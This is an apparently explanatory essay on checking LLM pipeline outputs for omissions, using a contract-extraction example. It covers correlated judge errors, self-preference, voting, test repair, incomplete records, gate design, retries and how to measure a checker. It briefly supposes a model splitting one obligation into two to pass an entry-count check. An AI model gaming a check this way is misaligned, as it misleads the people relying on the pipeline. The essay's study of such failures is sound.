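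Goel and colleagues found that similarity also affects verdicts. When nine models judged other models' free-text answers without a reference solution, each gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and scores were still correlated, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.65.

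This extends earlier findings about self-preference, in which models tend to rate their own text above other text. Khullar and colleagues cite research that links self-preference to predictability, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and their own text is predictable to them. They also cite a study that found models prefer text from related models. A model judging a list written by itself or a related model might be too lenient about how the list is written, but these studies didn't measure whether it overlooks missing items.

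Adding more models doesn't necessarily help if the answer is chosen by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the difficulty was identifying which model was right.

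Extraction from a contract has an advantage here because a checker can compare each entry with the text instead of relying on a vote. If only one model out of 15 lists the breach-reporting duty and quotes the clause, a majority vote would discard the entry, but a checker can read the clause and keep the duty on the list. Pooling the models' lists is therefore better than voting for catching omissions, though the pooled list also includes every model's false entries and needs pruning.

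### Why can an independent judge still miss the clause?

Using a different checker makes it less likely that the check will miss the same things the producer missed, but it doesn't make an open question easier to answer. If the company sends the contract and the list of 16 obligations to another vendor's model and asks whether anything important is missing, the model still has to search the whole contract for obligations that aren't on the list. It can miss some even if its mistakes are entirely independent of the producer's.

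Song's new-call reviews come close to this situation. The prompt asked for five things, and the last was whether anything important was missing. The reviewer found 48% of the planted factual errors but only 19% of the planted omissions. The earlier conversation can't explain the gap, since the reviewer never saw it.

Song's own manuscript is an example of how a narrower question can help. One new session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors. A later session, which concentrated on the references, found 10 more: seven entries with invented or incorrect author names, and three works that the text cited but the reference list lacked. The exercise was informal and included no count of the errors that remained. But both sessions were new, so a fresh conversation alone can't explain why the later one found the missing references.

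*VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a checking system for long tasks, gives several reasons why a model can usefully check work by the same model. The checker may see several drafts that disagree, focus on one claim at a time, or look up evidence for that claim. It can also use checks written by people and procedures learned from past failures. Only these stored checks are likely to help with something that every draft left out, because they can include the missing item explicitly.

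For the contract, such a check might be worded, "Does the contract set a deadline for reporting a data breach, and is that deadline on the list?" The original model could probably answer this correctly, while a more independent model asked an open question might not mention the clause. However, someone has to think of data breaches beforehand to write the specific question.

### What can running a program add?

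A program's output doesn't depend on a model's prediction of it, so running the program is a very independent check. Chen and colleagues used execution to improve the test suites their models had written, which had been rejecting 58% to 92% of correct programs.

They first discarded every suite that rejected a probe, a program already known to be correct. Among the remaining suites, the share of other correct programs rejected fell to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of suites remained, depending on the model. The probe also can't detect a suite that is too lenient. A quarter of the remaining suites from Mistral-7B, the weakest model at writing them, accepted every program, correct or not.

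Chen and colleagues then repaired the failing suites, which the model couldn't fix itself, instead of discarding them. Most of the faulty tests had a sensible input but the wrong expected output, so the researchers ran the known-correct program on that input and substituted its result. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught almost 95% of wrong programs. For Mistral-7B, the number of usable suites rose more than tenfold.

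The measured performance of the repaired suites also depended on which models had written the programs used to test them. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B's surviving suites rejected 1.0% of correct programs from Qwen models but 6.4% of those from three other model families. Repaired Mistral suites rejected 16.1% of the programs from those other families. The suites seem to rely on incidental features of a particular coding style. A developer who tests a checker only on work from the same family of models could similarly overestimate how well it performs.

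Execution corrects the tests already in a suite, but it doesn't add tests for situations the model never considered. It also requires a correct program, which is often what the task is meant to produce. The company with the contract could run the checker on older contracts whose lists of obligations lawyers have confirmed as complete. If the checker reports missing obligations there, its reports on new contracts deserve less trust. This tests the checker but doesn't recover any obligations omitted from the new contract's list.

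### What happens when the record has gaps?

Code can check some facts by searching an outside record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, compared model judges with such a search. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that specify how the internet works, because the publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaces which. They wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced RFC, then gave four judges the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents and asked them to flag the citation as out of date.

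The judges caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 from the texts alone. They caught 47 or 48 when given a correct line from the index, and a plain lookup caught all 48. The judges also raised fewer false alarms with the index, but on this task a few lines of code would have done the same job at almost no cost.

Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it described 24 of the outdated documents as still in force. These are the judges' catches on those 24:

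| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The record made every judge worse on these cases, even though the texts were still in the prompt. Most misses came with no comment. The result was similar when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the replacements.

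The judges in effect treated a gap in the record as evidence that there was nothing to find, even when the line truthfully read "no replacement recorded". With that wording, Gemini caught 6 of the 24, and the other judges improved by two at most. A warning worked much better for three of the four judges, but it brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that were still in force, the same number as with no record.

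A pipeline can avoid this dependence by keeping the two checks separate. With half the record missing, the lookup still catches the other 24 outdated citations. Suppose the judge sees only the texts, and code flags an answer if either the judge or the lookup finds a problem. The counts above imply that this would catch 47 of the 48 with Gemini or GPT-5.5 as the judge, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. When the judges got the incomplete record along with the texts, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each, and Gemma 23. Shah and colleagues didn't test the combined check, which would keep the text-only judges' false alarms.

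The faults in this experiment were wrong citations, so the judges always had text to examine, and the omissions were in the record. A company that gives its checker a standard list of supplier obligations runs the same risk. If the list doesn't mention data breaches, the checker may be less likely to notice the breach-reporting clause than if it had only the contract.

### Are people better at noticing omissions?

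A human checker is probably less likely than another model to share the producer's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising outcome makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The figures also concern forecasting rather than reading documents.

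Being independent doesn't make people good at finding omissions, though. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave human readers and models chains of reasoning with planted flaws. Both found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or a fabrication. The models also detected omissions inconsistently when the researchers repeated the same check five times. Final approval by a person therefore isn't a dependable way to catch what the models missed.

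A human checker's independence also depends on what they read first. A compliance officer with the contract and the list side by side can find the breach-reporting clause, but may mostly confirm the 16 entries already there. The check would be more independent if the officer marked up the contract before opening the list, though that would mean repeating the extraction by hand. Doing this for every contract would be too slow, but a small sample would give the company the complete lists it needs to measure how often its producer and checker miss the same items.

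## Where should a pipeline put its checks, and what should it do with the results?

Suppose a pipeline has five steps and each keeps 95% of the items it receives. Then 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of the items reach the final output. If a check after every step recovers half of what that step lost, each step in effect keeps 97.5%, and 88.1% of the items survive. If a single check at the end compares the final output with the source and recovers half of the total loss, 88.7% survive, which is about the same result with a fifth of the checking calls.

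The five checks preserve slightly fewer items than the final check because later steps can lose an item again after an early check has restored it. To match the final check, each of the five would have to recover about 53% of the items its step loses. But the final check performs this well only if it has access to the source. If it has only the fourth step's output, it can restore only what the fifth step lost, and 79.4% of the items survive.

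False alarms also add up across gates. If each of five independent gates stops 2.7% of sound outputs, about 13% of flawless runs will be stopped at least once. At 32.1% per gate, about 86% will.

### When is an early check worth its cost?

An early check can be worthwhile because it is easier than a late one. Comparing a list of obligations with the contract takes roughly one decision per clause, while a finished memo may cover three duties in one sentence or mention the same duty twice. If the easier comparison lets each early check recover 70% of the items its step lost, 92.7% of the items survive, clearly more than with the final check.

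It can also stop later steps from relying on incomplete output. The arithmetic above leaves this out because it treats each step as only passing items along. Suppose the contract pipeline also rates the supplier's overall risk from the list before it drafts the memo. If the list lacks the breach-reporting clause, the rating may be wrong as well, and adding the clause to the finished memo won't correct it. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, likewise objects to multiplying success rates together because steps don't fail independently; later ones reuse earlier output and may amplify a defect.

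Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, tested whether errors in recorded runs of AI agents cause later ones. They had a model rewrite the step that contained an early error, kept the results of all tool calls unchanged, and let the run continue. Another model then judged whether the later error still occurred. They kept a link between two kinds of error only if repairing the earlier one made the later one less common. This supports checking before a step that draws conclusions, though models did both the repairing and the judging.

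Losses also tend to concentrate in one place. If extraction keeps 80% of the obligations and drafting keeps 95% of those, 76% reach the memo. A check that recovers half of what extraction missed raises this to 85.5%, while one that recovers half of what drafting dropped raises it only to 78%. The model-based check in the contract pipeline therefore belongs after extraction, and a few lines of code can confirm that the memo mentions every extracted entry.

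The whole result is still worth checking even when there are checks between steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that interactions between components can cause failures even when every component works as designed. For instance, the list may correctly include a 72-hour deadline from the main contract and a 24-hour deadline from an annex, and the memo may repeat both without indicating which one applies.

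### What should the gate do with an answer?

A gate for the list of obligations might look like this:

```
retries = 0
open_gaps = empty list
loop:
    result = check(contract, obligations)
    save_to_log(contract, obligations, result)
    if result.status is "could not check":
        call_a_person(contract, obligations, result)
        stop
    open_gaps = open_gaps + result.missing
    open_gaps = gaps still absent from obligations
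    if open_gaps is empty:
        draft_memo(obligations)
        stop
    if retries is 2:
        call_a_person(contract, obligations, open_gaps)
        stop
    obligations = add_quoted_items(contract, obligations, open_gaps)
    retries = retries + 1
```

The check always gets the contract as well as the list. Its reply should have fixed fields that code can read, such as:

```
status:       gaps found
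clauses read: 1 to 42
missing:      report a data breach within 72 hours
clause:       17.3
quotation:    "shall notify the Customer within 72 hours"
```

The "clauses read" field matters for a pass, since an empty list of gaps means little if the checker only got half the contract.

Developers can easily get that last part wrong. An early version of Rajah's graph system gave document passages a fixed share of the prompt and stopped adding them as soon as one didn't fit. If the first passage was too long, the model got none of them and answered that no information was available, although the search had found the right text. Fixing this raised the score on questions about companies' earnings calls from 0.385 to 0.718. Rajah found the problem after testing and discarding three other explanations, and recommends logging how many retrieved characters reach the prompt. Developers could use the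 same count to check whether a verification prompt contained the whole contract.

The program also keeps a list of open gaps, because a check that gives varying answers will eventually pass a bad output. Suppose a check detects a missing obligation 42.3% of the time, independently on each run, and the repair step fails to add it. If the program did not keep earlier findings, it would call a person only if the check detected the gap three times in a row, which would happen 7.6% of the time. Otherwise, the incomplete list of obligations would pass the first time the check missed the gap. With a list of open gaps, one detection keeps the gap open until the obligation is added or a person dismisses the gap.

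A pipeline needs a separate status for "could not check", because a timeout isn't a pass, and counting it as a rejection can also cause problems. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for finding mathematical proofs, traces a failure of its verifier to the combination of an error path that treated errors as rejections and a rule requiring unanimity. If three checkers must all approve, each crashes independently 5% of the time, and a crash counts as a rejection, the pipeline will reject about 14% of sound outputs because of crashes alone.

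Retries need a time limit as well as a maximum number. One run of Rajah's system spent 38 minutes retrying during an outage and produced nothing. Each call was then given a deadline. The system skips and reports a single bad chunk of text, but raises an error if every chunk fails, so that nobody mistakes an outage for an empty collection.

### Halting or carrying on with a warning

A developer must also choose what happens when the retries run out. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) adds two options to DSPy, a framework for writing pipelines of model calls. With either one, the developer writes a condition and an error message. If a step's output fails the condition, DSPy reruns the step with the failed output and the message in the prompt, up to a maximum number of retries. If the output still fails, an "Assert" halts the pipeline, while a "Suggest" logs a warning and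 moves on to the next step. The condition can be ordinary code or another model call, so a verification prompt can be used in an Assert or a Suggest.

They tested "Suggest" on four tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the test results in percent, without any example answers in the prompts:

| Task | What the conditions targeted | Wider result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several searches | Conditions passed: 66.2 → 88.0 | Correct answers: 41.6 → 43.0 |
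| Long answers with citations | Faithful citations: 78.8 → 90.8 | Contains the answer: 60.2 → 60.4 |
| Quiz questions | Correct format: 37.6 → 98.8 | Valid quiz questions: 30.5 → 70.5 |
| Tweets | No hashtags: 19.8 → 67.6 | Overall quality: 30.5 → 30.6 |

Retrying made the outputs meet the conditions far more often, but improved the overall result much less on three of the four tasks. The quiz task was the exception, probably because its conditions covered most of what makes a quiz question valid: the right format, and the known correct answer among the choices. The search conditions required short queries that differed from one another, which is only loosely connected to answering correctly.

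Retrying also made the tweets worse. The share that contained the right answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, and the share faithful to the source fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the conditions conflicted, so that fixing one undid another. A repair step in the contract pipeline could likewise cause new omissions. To prevent this, the step could return only additions, as in the gate above, or code could restore any entry that disappears without a recorded reason.

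The model is old, and a current model would rarely need retries to produce the correct format. The gap between passing a check and doing the task well is less likely to have gone away, because it depends on what the developer chose to check. If the condition is "the list has at least 15 entries", a model may well meet it by splitting one obligation into two.

Halting the pipeline seems right when a breach-reporting duty is missing, but a warning is enough for a missing page reference, provided someone reads it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" among the ways that teams of agents fail, and a pipeline that logs every gap and drafts the memo anyway is an example.

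### Matching the repair to the gap

Calling something "incomplete" doesn't tell the program how to fix it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, designed a checker that assigns each faulty step to one of three types, each with its own repair. It works on questions that a model answers through a series of searches:

| Type of gap | Repair |
|---|---|
| The claim conflicts with the evidence | Retract the claim |
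| The evidence is about something else | Search again |
| The evidence is relevant but doesn't establish the claim | Search for the missing link |

The checker combines prompts to a language model with a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On 181 steps labelled by people, its F1 for detecting a gap was 72.0, compared with 70.1 for a language model alone. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't show that the combination detects gaps better. The third type is the closest to an omission, but it had only nine cases, and annotators agreed on it least.

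A checker that flags nearly every step can score well on whole questions even if it does no better than guessing on individual steps. Two of the checkers Ji and colleagues tested flagged about 95% of all steps. When scored on whether they had flagged anything in a question the model got wrong, they reached an F1 of 91.4, higher than StepGap's 81.2. On individual steps, their balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, while StepGap's was 60.6%.

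Ji and colleagues also used the checker's verdicts as a reward in training, because a model can detect a gap and still go on to answer. The reward penalised answering straight after a gap and favoured the repair that matched the gap. This raised the share of exactly correct answers from 32.1% to 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 28.1% to 25.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. They had tuned the size of the rewards on Qwen, which may explain the difference.

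For the contract, three repairs would probably cover most cases. If an obligation is missing, the program adds it with its clause. If an entry has the wrong deadline, the program calls the model again to extract the deadline from that clause. If the checker can't determine whether a clause creates an obligation, the gate should send the clause to a person, because asking the same question again is unlikely to help.

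### Can the gate run without a model?

The fixed rules in Rajah's system reject vague relations such as "relates to", pronouns used as names, and bare figures such as "$18.4 billion" listed as entities. The program drops these records instead of guessing how to repair them. With the rules and several other features on, entities named by a pronoun fell from two to none and duplicate relations from seven to none, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the rules separately.

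Such rules can't find missing relations, and they can cause new omissions, because when the program rejects a name, it also drops every relation attached to it. One rule, against names like "Babbage's father", is off by default because about half of the names it caught were legitimate, such as "Ampère's force law". In the contract pipeline, a rule that rejects entries without a number or a date would remove vague entries, but it would also remove the duty to keep customer data confidential.

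Elina tested code-only gates in more detail. *Maat* is a commercial system that checks what one agent hands to the next against a fixed set of rules, such as a maximum discount or the fields an invoice must contain. In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount where the rules allow 10%, and the gate stops the invoice. Elina planted faults in the data for six simulated workflows, from hospital triage to insurance claims, and ran them with and without the gate. Fixed checks scored the results.

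The published results changed a lot after an audit. The first version reported gains in all six workflows, but three of the scoring programs had given full marks to any run that stopped early, whether or not the gate had found a real fault. A hand review of all 94 stops found that 35 were false alarms, caused by defects in the gate. The corrected changes in score depend on how those stops count:

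| Workflow | Only runs that finished or stopped for a verified fault | Every unverified stop counted as failed work |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and invoicing | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Mapping business processes | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The middle column makes the gate look better than it is because it leaves out the gate's mistakes. The last column makes the gate look worse than it is if a person can restart a stopped run in a minute, but it is the better guide for a pipeline that nobody watches. Elina says the company has since fixed the defects that caused the false alarms and tested the fixes on the saved outputs, but not yet in new runs.

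In two cases, the rules were switched on but applied to the wrong data, so the gate produced useless or false findings. A badly configured rule will be wrong every time. Elina concludes that developers should try each rule on realistic data before they take it as a good sign that the rule reports no problems.

### How often do checks fail in existing systems?

MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how common missing and faulty checks are. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, it sorts failures from 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 kinds. Problems with verifying the task make up 23.5% of the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists missing or incomplete verification at 8.2% and incorrect verification at 9.1%. So these systems had a check that approved bad work about as often as they lacked a proper check, and adding more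 checks would address only part of the problem.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also applied the taxonomy to its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% and 50%. The paper concludes that verification failures strongly predict task failure. That is partly true by definition, because an agent that gives a wrong final answer has usually approved that answer at some point. The figures don't show that better checks would have prevented the failures.

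All these percentages depend on models to label the failures, and models disagree about the labels. Hou and colleagues gave five open models or model families the MAST runs with a plain prompt, and the models found between 5.8% and 31.5% of the labelled errors. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, also found that judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed on the kind of failure.

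*MAESTRO* also found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that the typical fault depends on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly gave incomplete answers, while GPT-4o mini tended to give complete but wrong ones. A team that switches models may therefore need a different check.

In some pipelines, no step is responsible for checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that gave a confident probability even though its later stages never verified that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. This is a single case, but the memo-writing step in the contract pipeline also doesn't check what the earlier steps found.

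Giving the check to a separate call at least dedicates one part of the pipeline to it. Anthropic's 2024 essay on agents says that having one model instance answer a user while another screens for inappropriate requests tends to work better than having one call do both. The essay gives no figures, and screening for inappropriate requests isn't the same as looking for omissions. It also suggests using several prompts with different voting thresholds to balance false positives against false negatives. A developer can only do this after measuring both.

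### How to test a check before relying on it

The company can measure both rates with a set of lists that lawyers have confirmed as complete:

1. Copy each list and remove one known obligation from the copy.
2. Run the check on the intact list and on the copy, without telling the checker which is which.
3. Count a detection only if the check names the obligation that is missing.
4. Count a false alarm whenever the check flags an intact list.
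5. Read each false alarm, since the lawyers may have missed something too.

The third step guards against the mistake in *Maat*'s first scoring programs. A check that reports an imaginary insurance duty as missing from every list would flag all the incomplete lists without finding any real omission.

Testing a check on 100 lists gives only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If it catches 25 of 100 omissions, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 18% to 34%. If it wrongly flags 3 of 100 intact lists, the interval for its false-alarm rate is about 1% to 8%. On 800 intact outputs, that could mean 8 false flags or nearly 70, so at least as much of the testing budget should go to intact lists as to damaged ones.

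The choice of which entries to remove also affects the test result. If the developer deletes random entries from a list that the model wrote, the model was able to find every deleted item. Real outputs omit the items the model failed to find, and a checker that shares its blind spots will miss more of those, so the test will make the check look better than it is. Starting from lawyers' lists avoids some of this. It is better still to run the extraction step on the same contracts and remove from those lists the obligations it misses.

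After launch, the company should repeat the measurement on real outputs. Reading the flagged outputs shows how many flags are right, but not how many omissions the check missed, so someone also has to read a random sample of the outputs that passed. If a full reading of 50 passed lists finds eight with omissions, roughly 16% of all passed lists probably have them, although a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. A change in the model, prompt or type of contract is a reason to measure again.

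### What the rates mean for 1,000 outputs

Suppose the pipeline produces 1,000 lists, of which 200 have an omission. The company can use either a cautious check, which flags few lists, or an eager one, which flags many more. If the two checks have the rates assumed in the first two rows, the results are:

| | Cautious check | Eager check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 24.6% | 42.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 32.1% |
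| Faulty lists flagged | 49 | 85 |
| Sound lists flagged | 22 | 257 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 25% |
| Faulty lists that pass | 151 | 115 |
| Share of passed lists that are faulty | 16.2% | 17.5% |

The eager check catches 36 more faulty lists but raises 235 more false flags. If each review takes ten minutes, the company spends about 57 hours reviewing the eager check's flags, compared with 12 hours for the cautious check's.

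A random sample of 341 lists would include about 68 faulty ones, so the eager check finds only 17 more for the same amount of reading. The company could do better in the same time by reviewing the 71 lists that the cautious check flags and 270 random lists from those it passes. If reviewers notice every omission in the lists they read, this would catch about 93 faulty lists, eight more than the eager check. Passing the eager check is also slightly weaker evidence that a list is complete than passing the cautious check, even though the eager check detects a much larger share of faulty lists.

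These results depend on how common omissions are. In a test where half the lists are damaged, 90% of the cautious check's flags are right. For the same check, the share is 69% when 20% of lists are faulty, and it falls to 32% if the company improves its extraction step until only 5% are faulty. A gate that made sense at launch may therefore need a stricter threshold, or removal, after extraction improves.

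### What does a pass certify?

A pass means only that the checker compared the output with certain requirements, in a certain part of the source, and reported no gap. The output may still have omissions.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify the result. "List every obligation in this contract" is a statement specification, and it provides no way to confirm that the list is complete. If a company writes down 30 kinds of obligation and has a checker look for each one, it has a solution specification, but a pass covers only those 30 kinds. An unusual duty, such as returning the customer's equipment within ten days, could still be missing.

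The scope of the source matters just as much. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the example of asking whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If a list of titles lacks the phrase, the answer is no when the list is the complete conference index, but unknown when the same list contains only the top 20 search results or covers only the main track. The researchers built 5,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in how much of the subject the evidence covered.

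Models from three families often treated partial evidence as complete, especially when the text only implied that the evidence was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced one error with another. Models either claimed too readily that something was absent or refused to confirm that it was absent when they could have. When the models had to write down what the question and the evidence each covered, the mistakes usually first appeared in their description of the evidence.

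A checker that reads the main contract but not its annexes may report that no data-breach deadline exists when the deadline is in an annex on security. Because the program sends the files to the checker, it should record which ones were covered instead of asking the model. The log entry for a pass could then read "30 kinds of obligation checked against clauses 1 to 42; annexes A and B not checked", which is more useful to the compliance officer than a green tick.

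### Cost, delay and people who stop looking

Adding a check with up to two retries after each step of a five-step pipeline can raise the number of model calls from five to 30, because each step and its check may run three times. Most runs will need fewer calls, but the slowest runs determine how long a user might have to wait. Running independent checks in parallel reduces the delay but not the cost. A gate can save money by ending a bad run early. In the corrected results for *Maat*, spending on model calls fell by 47% in the sales workflow and 53% in the insurance one, but by only 1% in software development. Anthropic advises adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome, and a check that hasn't been through a test like the one above hasn't met that standard.

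The least visible drawback of a check is that people may read less carefully once they know it exists. Suppose the compliance officer used to compare each memo with the contract, and caught 40% of the 200 faulty ones and missed 120. The company then adds the cautious check, which catches 49 and passes 151. If the officer still catches 40% of those, only about 90 get through. But if the officer starts to trust the passes and catches fewer than about 20%, more than 120 get through, which is worse than having no check. The 40% is invented, but the same can happen at other starting rates if attention drops far enough.

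A company can watch for this by occasionally putting a list with a known omission among those that passed, and counting how often the officer notices. It would have to tell the officer that some lists are planted, and remove them before anyone acts on them.
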